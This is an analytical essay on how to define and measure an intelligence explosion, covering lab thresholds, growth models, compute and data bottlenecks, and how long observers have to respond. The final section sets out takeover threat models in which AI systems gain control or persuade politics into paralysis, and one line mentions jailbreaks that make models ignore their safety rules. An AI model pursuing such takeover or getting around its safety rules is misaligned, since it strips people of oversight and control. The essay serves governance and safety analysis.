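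Their argument compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The computing power for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each system needs about a tenth as much of it to run as a year earlier, so a company could run 25 times as many systems each year as the year before. Once AI contributes as much research effort as people do, growth at that rate would make total research effort grow far faster than before.

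More research effort does not always speed up progress equally, however, because physical experiments and equipment shortages can hold up any number of researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect faster gains in mathematics and computer science than in drug development or high-energy physics. Progress could therefore be ten times faster on average, but 30 times faster in one field and only twice as fast in another. The century of technological progress may also begin when the explosion in AI is nearly over. For example, AI could improve very quickly for eight months and then stop, and the finished systems could transform other fields over the following decade.

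### Thresholds in company policies

An AI company that wants to act on an acceleration needs a threshold its staff can check. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. That version set the threshold for AI research at AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic reports that readers pointed out this could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 defined the threshold more clearly. Cotra describes it as a doubling of the rate of progress.

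Progress can speed up much less than researchers' productivity does. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a standard economic result to estimate how strongly research depends on each of its inputs. If a company spends its money efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in an input that takes a third of the budget raises output by about a third of 1 per cent. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that share stayed constant, doubling every researcher's productivity would raise total research effort by only 26 per cent, because the computing power for experiments would not have changed. Doubling total research effort would require researchers to become eight times as productive.

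According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic commits to pursue certain published goals once it reaches this threshold, whatever its competitors do. The goals come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which covers security, alignment, safeguards and policy.

OpenAI's corresponding policy, the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, set a higher multiplier. AI self-improvement would reach the "critical" level if a new generation of models took a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, or if an AI agent was better than human research scientists, whatever the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework included a level at which AI had substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates, but did not quantify "substantially".

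Three hypothetical histories show how far apart these thresholds are. In each, AI causes all of the speed-up, and the pace then returns to normal.

| Definition | Twice the pace for two years | Ten times the pace for two weeks | Six times the pace for eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sustained doubling | Met | Not met, unless two weeks count as sustained | Met |
| OpenAI, April 2025: five times the pace for several months | Not met | Not met | Met |
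| Davidson and Houlden: over three years in under one | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Chan and colleagues: years into months | Doubtful, since two years of progress take twelve months | Met only as a speed | Met |

Only the third history satisfies every definition. The first satisfies Anthropic's definition and perhaps none of the others, so a company could truthfully announce that it had crossed its threshold while other researchers denied that an explosion was under way. The threshold is reasonable despite this disagreement, because a company that waits for four years of progress to arrive in eight months leaves itself little time to prepare.

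### Acceleration without more people or chips

Cunningham and colleagues define *self-sustaining acceleration* as a state in which AI systems can accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training. A company that doubles its pace by buying twice as many chips and hiring twice as many people has not reached this state, although its customers may see the same improvement.

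Chan and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion as they define it. It is not sufficient, because self-sustaining acceleration can be very slow. If the growth rate of AI capabilities rose from 10 to 11 per cent over a decade, with people and chips held constant, the acceleration would be self-sustaining but hardly noticeable.

Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" much more strictly, as AI capabilities becoming infinite in a finite time. Chan and colleagues regard that outcome as a sign that a model has broken down, since researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Chan and colleagues could therefore call a period of progress an intelligence explosion when Cunningham and colleagues would not, even if both groups agreed on what had happened.

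Davidson and colleagues allow an explosion without lasting acceleration, while Chan and colleagues require the acceleration to be self-sustaining. These definitions can conflict, depending on what causes the acceleration. Suppose AI takes over a laboratory's research during one year, and the pace rises tenfold and then stays constant. If better software made the takeover possible, progress was feeding on itself during that year, so the acceleration was self-sustaining while it lasted and the papers need not disagree. If new chips made it possible, the acceleration may never have been self-sustaining, in which case the papers disagree about whether to call it an explosion.

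Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary accelerations, which they call growth spurts, because AI is likely to help with some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency nearly doubles. If efficiency normally triples in a year, this gain equals about seven and a half months of ordinary progress. The people working on the improved process would see a hundredfold gain in perhaps a few weeks, but the company as a whole would see a short spurt and then a return to the old pace until AI also improved the other process.

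Some accelerations may also stay narrow. AI could speed up its own development just by getting better at finding improved algorithms, without getting better at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with rapid gains in software, mathematics and other fields where a computer can quickly check an answer. This would count as an explosion under a definition based on progress in algorithms, but might amount to very little under one based on economically useful abilities.

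### What the measurements show so far

Cunningham and colleagues turn their definition into a test by multiplying three quantities. The acceleration is self-sustaining if

*growth in efficiency per unit of research effort × growth in research effort per unit of capability × growth in capability per unit of efficiency > 1*

They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They set the third quantity at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency raises the index by about seven points. Nobody knows the second quantity. For the product to exceed 1, each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Seven such gains nearly triple research effort, which is what the next tripling of efficiency requires.

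To see whether AI has reached this level, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Around the start of this period, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent a point, below the required 15 per cent, which would have made them about nine times as productive.

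Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress has not yet become self-sustaining, but they stress that the calculation is rough. Some corrections would strengthen their conclusion. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Engineers' productivity is also only one part of research effort, so if labour counts for a third, a fourfold gain in productivity raises effort by about 59 per cent, or 3 per cent a point.

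Other corrections have the opposite effect. The 9 per cent is an average, and early models probably contributed little of the gain. If all of it came with the last eight points, each of those points added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the existing estimate of 9 per cent. If research effort has been growing fivefold a year while efficiency triples, the threshold rises to about 23 per cent. Such growth in effort is possible, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The test is mainly useful for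 identifying what companies need to measure.

Chan and colleagues read the same work as showing that AI's contribution is still below the level that would trigger an explosion but is probably approaching it. In a METR study of August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting competitions, gave an 8 per cent chance.

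The evidence is closer to Anthropic's own threshold of a twofold acceleration. The company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. METR's later figure was 1.9, yet Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold. The difference between 1.9 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any method for measuring AI progress, so METR's figure cannot establish whether Anthropic crossed it.

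The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the rate of AI progress had not kept rising. If he is right, this is evidence against self-sustaining acceleration, which requires progress to keep speeding up, but not against a sustained doubling, because a pace that doubled once and then stayed level would meet Anthropic's threshold and still fit Naam's description. Nor can the two be told apart using figures on how much research AI performs, such as Anthropic's index of automated research, because AI could take over a quarter of the work without changing the pace if that quarter had never limited the laboratory's progress.

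### The pace of progress without AI

A progress multiplier compares the observed pace of progress with what the pace would have been if AI had contributed nothing. Every leading laboratory now uses AI, so the second pace is always an estimate. The usual estimate is the pace in some earlier period, which is a good guide only if nothing else has changed since then.

METR's figure of 1.9, which takes the pace before October 2025 as its baseline, illustrates the difficulty. If AI was already making Anthropic's progress 10 per cent faster before that date, the baseline includes some of AI's contribution, and the true multiplier is 1.9 times 1.1, or about 2.1. If AI had contributed nothing before that date, but extra chips and staff would since have raised the pace by 20 per cent without it, the multiplier is 1.9 divided by 1.2, or about 1.6. Neither adjustment is extreme, but they put the multiplier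 on opposite sides of two.

The baseline may also move during the explosion. Suppose that growth in computing power stops in 2029 and that progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace. If AI doubles that reduced pace, progress continues as fast as before. The multiplier is two, but a comparison with the historical pace shows no acceleration. The historical comparison is more useful for judging whether laws and institutions can keep up, since they face the same pace as before, but it is badly misleading as a measure of how much AI contributes to its own development.

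Even the amount of progress in a normal year is disputed. Suppose a laboratory makes its algorithms 30 times more efficient in six months. If efficiency normally triples in a year, this is 3.1 years of progress and the multiplier is about six. If it normally grows tenfold, this is one and a half years of progress and the multiplier is about three. The same gain therefore meets Davidson and Houlden's condition of more than three years of progress in less than one under the first assumption but not the second, even if the pace holds for the rest of the year.

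These estimates of normal progress are also indirect. Researchers usually take the growth in AI capabilities, subtract the part that extra computing power explains, and credit the remainder to better algorithms. In the simplest version, capability C equals algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so A is C divided by T. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that this version is wrong, because new algorithms have helped large training runs much more than small ones. They suggest that in an extreme case the formula might be C = min(A, T) × T, where better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them.

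Suppose A and T both start at 100, so either formula gives a capability of 10,000. Automated researchers then make A ten times larger without any new chips. Capability rises to 100,000 under the simple formula but stays at 10,000 under the other until T grows. The real relationship is probably somewhere in between. But if it is at all like the second formula, part of what people count as a normal year of software progress came from that year's new chips, and a software-driven explosion would lack that part. AI researchers could then discover ten years' worth of algorithms but gain much less than ten years' worth of capability.

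Experiments inside the laboratories could narrow the uncertainty. Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying how much labour and computing power research teams get, or running controlled trials of how much more productive researchers become with a more capable model. A team that kept last year's model would provide only part of the missing comparison, because it would still read the code and use the discoveries of colleagues who had the new one.

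## The shape of growth and the time each round of improvement takes

A progress multiplier describes the pace of progress at one moment. Some people who call an intelligence explosion fast mean that the pace increases, with each improvement making the next one come sooner. Researchers study this possibility with equations from growth economics. The dates these equations give depend on numbers that nobody has measured well and on the assumption that AI improves continuously.

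### Three shapes of growth

The simplest equation is

*dA/dt = kA^p*

A is the level of AI technology, such as how efficiently a laboratory's software turns computing power into results, and dA/dt is how much A rises per unit of time. The constant k sets the initial pace, and the exponent p determines how much a higher A speeds up further gains.

If p is 1, doubling A doubles the monthly gain, so A grows by the same percentage every month, which is exponential growth. If p is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the percentage rises with A, and growth is super-exponential. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

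| p | Shape of growth | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 2 times | 31 years |
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | 1.41 times | 11.2 years |
| 1 | Exponential | The same | 5 years |
| 1.39 | Super-exponential | 0.76 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | Super-exponential | 0.5 times | 1.9 years |

When p is 2, the doublings take a year, six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. Mathematically, A therefore becomes infinite at the end of the second year. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called singular.

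In this equation, all super-exponential growth is singular, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose a system's ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on. Its growth is super-exponential, but its ability is finite at every date. According to Ord, researchers who use singular curves think only that real progress might follow such a curve for a while before something stops it.

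### When AI research speeds itself up

Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation for how research produces new technology:

*dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, and if it is 0.5, doubling them produces only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises.

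Now suppose AI does all of the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A gives

*dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)*

where c is a constant. This is the first equation again, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. Growth is super-exponential if p is above 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r = λ/β > 1 and call r the returns to research effort. It is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. If r is 2, each doubling of research yields two doublings of quality, which more than pays for the next doubling of research. If r is 0.5, each doubling of research yields only half a doubling of quality, and progress slows down.

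Ord uses the letter r for the exponent called p here, not for the ratio λ/β. Both quantities have their threshold at 1, but they generally differ. For example, if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, λ/β is 2 but the exponent is 1.5.

It is clearer for some efficiency improvements than for others how much labour they add. If software gets cheaper to run, a company can run proportionally more copies. More efficient training instead gives the company a better model, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that this model counts for proportionally more researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

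### Estimates of the returns to research

The most cited estimates of r come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which covers computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, a method in which a system learns by trial and error. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the papers published in each field, and compared this with estimates of how quickly the field's software had improved. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold.

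The uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, so its lower end is just above 1. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include 1, so they are compatible with either an explosion or progress that fades.

The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. To measure output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

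They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. In their figures, computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. When each input is weighted by its share of the research budget, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency tripled each year, so r is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This measure omits outside research that OpenAI used. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would lower the growth in effort and raise r.

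Chan and colleagues list further reasons why the true value of r could differ from the estimates. Part of the measured progress may have depended on growth in computing power, in which case r would be lower if that growth stopped. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so r could be higher.

### The 17-month calculation

To see how quickly progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The exponent p is then 1.39, and r happens to be 1.39 too because β is so close to 1. Each doubling of software quality takes about 76 per cent (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before.

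They take 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, from a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The second doubling takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and so on. Nine doublings take

*4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months*

| Doubling | Length in months | Completed in month | Software quality (start = 1) | Pace afterwards (start = 1) |
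|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 7.9 | 4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 14.0 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 16.0 | 128 | 6.6 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 16.7 | 256 | 8.7 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

By the end, software improves more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

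Most of the progress comes near the end. After 12 months, 70 per cent of the time has passed, but only about 3.7 of the nine doublings have occurred. Software is then 13 times better than at the start, and it improves another 39-fold in the remaining five months. An observer at the 12-month mark would have seen the pace of progress slightly less than triple.

The result is very sensitive to r. With β kept at 1.01, nine doublings take a little over eight months at the upper end of the interval for r (2.09) and about eight years at the lower end (0.73), where each doubling takes about 21 per cent longer than the last. At a constant pace, they would take 40 months.

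Even an exact value of r would not determine the timing, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6, which is hard to believe because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic but hope that the ratio is still about right. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, β has to be 0.72. Each doubling then takes 82 per cent as long as the last, and the pace increases tenfold in about 23 months.

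The length of the first doubling matters just as much. A doubling every 4.5 months is a sixfold improvement each year. If software efficiency instead triples each year, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and all nine take 29 months. The calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace. If replacing human researchers with AI immediately tripled that pace, every doubling in the table would be reached in a third of the time, and the ninth would be complete in less than six months.

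Comparing the final pace with today's also depends on how much progress comes from computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent AI progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If that is right and the stock of chips stops growing, total progress initially falls to half its old pace. Software has to improve twice as fast to make up the loss, and it reaches that pace around the tenth month in the table. A tenfold pace in software would then be a fivefold pace in AI as a whole, and a year of ordinary AI progress would take about ten weeks instead of five.

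### Improvement in rounds

If the table continued forever, all the remaining doublings would happen within seven weeks of the ninth. The twentieth would take 18 hours and the thirtieth just over one hour. Ord's main objection to such calculations is that AI improves one system at a time rather than continuously. He compares this to a microphone near a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can get louder again, so the volume rises in steps.

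Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, such as a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so AI capability cannot become infinite by that date, however large the improvements become. Singular growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time.

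His theorem states the requirement exactly. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- A eventually exceeds every finite level if the rounds continue for ever.

Two of Ord's examples show that the size of each improvement matters little to this result. In the first, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. The total time is finite and the small gains add up without limit, so growth is singular. In the second, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, is infinite, so growth is not singular.

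However, the singular example is much slower. Suppose A starts at 1 in both. After three rounds, which take just under two years, A is 2.8 in the first example and 2,048 in the second. One round later, A is about 3.1 in the first and a number with more than 600 digits in the second. The first example reaches its singularity after about a hundred years. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to whether an explosion is fast. Ord warns that AI research running at a constant ten times its human pace could be dangerous even though the shape of the curve would not have changed.

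The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how generation time might shrink. Suppose AI systems do all the work of designing faster computers, and the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years. Real chip design keeps getting harder, and factories need time to make new chips, so Ord treats this as an instructive model rather than a forecast.

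Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system may be able to rewrite the program that manages its work within seconds, but it will soon run out of such improvements unless the model itself gets better. Designing a better method for a model's main training takes months, and developing a new way to print chips takes decades. He considers it plausible that an explosion would have several phases. Growth would start exponential at the pace set by people, speed up as AI shortened the rounds, and become exponential again, at a much higher rate, once the rounds could get no shorter. It would level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

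### How many systems there are to examine

Improving in rounds can also take longer than the calculated 17 months. Suppose the laboratory starts at the same pace and has the same exponent of 1.39, but each system does research at a fixed level of ability until its successor is ready. The table shows when the laboratory first has a system at least nine doublings better than the original.

| Length of each round | Time to nine doublings | New systems built | Improvement in the first round | Improvement in the last round |
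|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate rounds | 17 months | – | – | – |
| One month | 22 months | 22 | 1.1-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Three months | 30 months | 10 | 1.4-fold | 5.1-fold |

Real laboratories would probably fall somewhere in between, because they can use some improvements before the next system is finished.

The generation time determines how many systems an outside observer, such as a government institute that tests AI systems, will have to examine before the end. If each round takes three months, there will be ten systems, and the institute will have three months to examine each. If each round takes one month, there will be 22, but an institute whose tests take six weeks will fall further behind with every system.

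Longer rounds have the drawback of larger jumps between systems. With three-month rounds, the ninth system has 383 times the original quality, still below nine doublings, and the tenth has almost 2,000 times. An institute that found the ninth system barely safe would have no system of intermediate ability to test its methods on before the tenth arrived. Ord raises the same worry about recursive self-improvement in general, because larger jumps between models remove the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. He suggests governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and for later training in which a computer can check the answers.

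### Computing power for experiments

The equation that gives the 17 months includes diminishing returns, through β, but leaves out the other frictions. The most disputed is the supply of computing power for experiments, which stays fixed while the number of automated researchers grows.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far computing power and staff can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff. If companies responded by using much more computing power per employee, the two can probably replace each other to a large extent, and better-designed experiments could make up for a lack of chips.

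Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, an abundance of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu obtained an elasticity of 2.58, in which case the condition for an explosion would still be r above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers have to test ideas on models almost as large as the best existing ones. In that case, progress would depend on how many large experiments a company can afford, and each one gets more expensive as models grow. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10 in this version. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra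 experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. In the second version, this implies that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

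In Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolating from small experiments, a commonly proposed way around this limit, is not enough by itself. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is always sufficient, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many experiments, but the size of each one still grows in step with the largest models. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that, for example, a thousandth of full size is enough this year and a ten-thousandth is enough next year. More efficient algorithms don't help in this case, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion.

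Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which more researchers always help but computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort. The returns that matter for an explosion are then a third of r, which lowers the estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between about 0.4 and 0.6, below the threshold.

Even a strict limit on computing power may leave room for a large acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which the scarcer input eventually limits progress. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of at most about 30. This rules out singular growth, but a year of software progress at the normal pace would take only 12 days. The pace would later fall as ideas got harder to find, though the laboratory might make many years' worth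 of progress first.

### Training data

Data may also become scarce. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Forethought argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* that an explosion does not depend on ever more data, because software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data. An explosion would still need better data, and AI systems above human level would have to produce it themselves, because human experts cannot demonstrate how to do work that is beyond them. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not prevent it.

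### Tasks that AI cannot do

The 17 months begin only once AI does all of the research. Until then, people have to do the remaining tasks, which may hold up the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) writes that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are.

Tadepalli builds these factors into a model of AI research. In the model, the tasks that people still do set a ceiling on research output, even if automated labour is unlimited. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, all the human researchers can move to the remaining 10 per cent, so ten times as many people work on each of those tasks. If a laboratory needs every task in fixed proportions, the ceiling is ten times the original output. Tadepalli assumes that laboratories can partly substitute one kind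 of work for another, and with his figure for how easily they can do so, the ceiling is about 370 times the original output.

An explosion can therefore occur in his model without full automation if efficiency rises fast enough to keep multiplying the automated researchers and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. He expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. He estimates the return at 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (interval 0.60 to 8.22). He bases the capability estimate on how quickly the length of tasks that AI can complete has grown.

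An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations, which used values drawn from across the range of uncertainty. Efficiency was the weaker of the two margins in 80 per cent of the simulations. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress in efficiency, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. These results suggest that hard tasks are less of an obstacle than the limited supply of automated labour. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so 49 per cent is probably too high if a shortage of computing power for either slows research.

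The estimate for capability also assumes that automation continues at a steady rate through the hardest tasks. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, doubts that AI can learn every research skill quickly. He argues that designing experiments, judging which ideas are promising and coordinating many projects, among other skills, take real-world experience to learn. If he is right, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete could keep doubling while people still had to do the last few per cent of research tasks.

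### Training runs of three months or more

In the table of doublings, each doubling after the second takes less than three months, but training a leading model can take three months or longer. A laboratory could match that pace only if it trained models faster, improved them without retraining, or made each new model more than twice as good as the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that training need not delay progress, because better algorithms have always made training runs and experiments more efficient. If that continues, labs could keep shortening both.

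Laboratories can use each gain in training efficiency only once, however. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. After nine doublings of efficiency, a run that once took three months would take about four hours, but the resulting model would be no better than the original. A laboratory that wanted both faster training and better models would have to divide the gain, so it could not get both the full improvement in the table and the full reduction in generation time.

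A laboratory can avoid much of the delay of a full training run by improving a model after its main training, but if these improvements soon run out, it has to wait for the next full run before it can progress much further.

Even if frictions prevent an explosion, progress may still be much faster than it would be without AI. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* simulates a system in which the feedback is always too weak to amplify itself. The system still reaches two capability thresholds earlier than it would without feedback, and the time saved tends to be greater for more distant thresholds.

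## The window between detection and the point of no return

Suppose two governments face the same 17-month acceleration, but one notices it in the third month and the other in the fourteenth. The explosion is equally fast for both under any definition based on milestones, the progress multiplier or the shape of growth. Yet the first government has more than a year to act, while the second has about three months.

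A rival definition takes this difference into account:

*An intelligence explosion is fast for an observer if the observer's response window is shorter than the observer's response time.*

The response window runs from detection to the point of no return, so

*response window = time from onset to point of no return − detection lag*

and the explosion is fast for the observer whenever

*detection lag + response time > time from onset to point of no return*

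The last line implies that a government gains exactly as much from noticing a month earlier as from acting a month faster.

In the invented history of 2031, the government had a window of four months but needed six to put a rule into force, so the explosion was fast for the government. The laboratory's managers had a window of seven months, so the same explosion was not fast for them if they could halt their own training runs within a week.

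The response window has a practical advantage over development time because people can measure it without agreeing on when the explosion began. The managers had their evidence on 1 April and could change the outcome until 1 November, so their window was seven months. Someone who dates the onset to 1 July, when the process began to amplify itself, gets a shorter development time and a detection lag of minus three months, because the evidence came before the onset. The window is still seven months. However, measuring it requires knowing when the point of no return comes, which is harder to determine than the onset.

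### Earlier versions of the idea

Bostrom chose his classes of takeoff by what people could do during them. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes the main advantage of a slow takeoff as time to adapt and respond. When users find a way to trick today's language models into ignoring their safety rules, developers can fix the flaw in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might have to fix every such flaw before releasing the system.

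*Redefining Fast Takeoff* goes further and argues that people's ability to influence the outcome of a takeoff is what matters, rather than calendar time. It accepts that this ability is closely related to the takeoff's speed in many scenarios, but says that it doesn't have to be.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares keeping control of fast change to stopping a car (x-risk means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Even perfect brakes are useless if the driver has no time to react. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes two seconds to notice an obstacle travels 56 metres before braking. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less control.

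Climate scientists have an almost identical test. *Tipping points too risky to bet against* (Lenton et al., 2019) considers whether people still have any control over large and possibly irreversible changes in the climate. It defines urgency as the reaction time to an alert divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome, in a formula reproduced on the website Resilience. If the result is above 1, "we have lost control". The government of 2031 needs six months to react and has four months left, so its result is 1.5.

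This ratio is more informative than a yes or no, because a parliament might get from 1.5 to below 1 by shortening its summer recess, but probably not from 10. Lenton and colleagues also multiply urgency by risk, meaning the probability of the outcome times the damage it would do, and call a situation an emergency only if both are high. Risk matters for AI too, since an intelligence explosion can be too fast for a government to respond to and still do no harm. The definition at the top of this section adapts their ratio to an intelligence explosion, adding a named observer and a separate term for the detection lag.

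### The argument by premises

The case for judging speed by the response window has four premises, from which two conclusions follow:

1. The speed of an explosion matters because it decides whether people can still change the outcome.
2. People cannot respond to an explosion they have not noticed.
3. A response changes the outcome only if it takes effect before the point of no return.
4. Explosions with the same development time can differ in when people notice them and in when it becomes too late.
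5. So an observer can respond successfully only if the response window is at least as long as the response time (from 2 and 3).
6. So development time alone does not measure the danger (from 1, 4 and 5).

The first premise leaves out the danger that one project wins everything. Ord points out that recursive self-improvement makes this more likely by widening the gap between the leading system and a rival a few months behind. In the 17-month timeline, a leader at month 3 has software about 1.6 times as good as that of a rival three months behind. By month 17, the leader's software is about 16 times as good. This danger comes from the pace of improvement and would exist even if everyone had watched the explosion from the first day. The premise does cover the fear behind most of the older definitions, which is that people will have no time to react.

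The second premise also has exceptions, because some safeguards work even if no one notices anything. The first objection below covers these safeguards.

Development time still often limits the window. If nobody has evidence of the explosion before it starts, and the point of no return comes before it ends, a five-day explosion leaves at most five days to respond. However, a long development time doesn't guarantee a long window, because people may be unaware of the explosion for nearly all of that time.

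### When it becomes too late

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defines the point of no return as the day people working to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. He thinks this could happen years before superhuman AI is in use.

In one scenario, a superhuman system is still isolated from the world, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other groups will soon build and release their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. The AI systems may need years to take over, but it is already too late to stop them. In another, limited AI systems spread through the economy while safety research falls behind, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. In the last, AI is good at little except persuasion, but its use has left politics so divided that no company or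 government will take a warning seriously.

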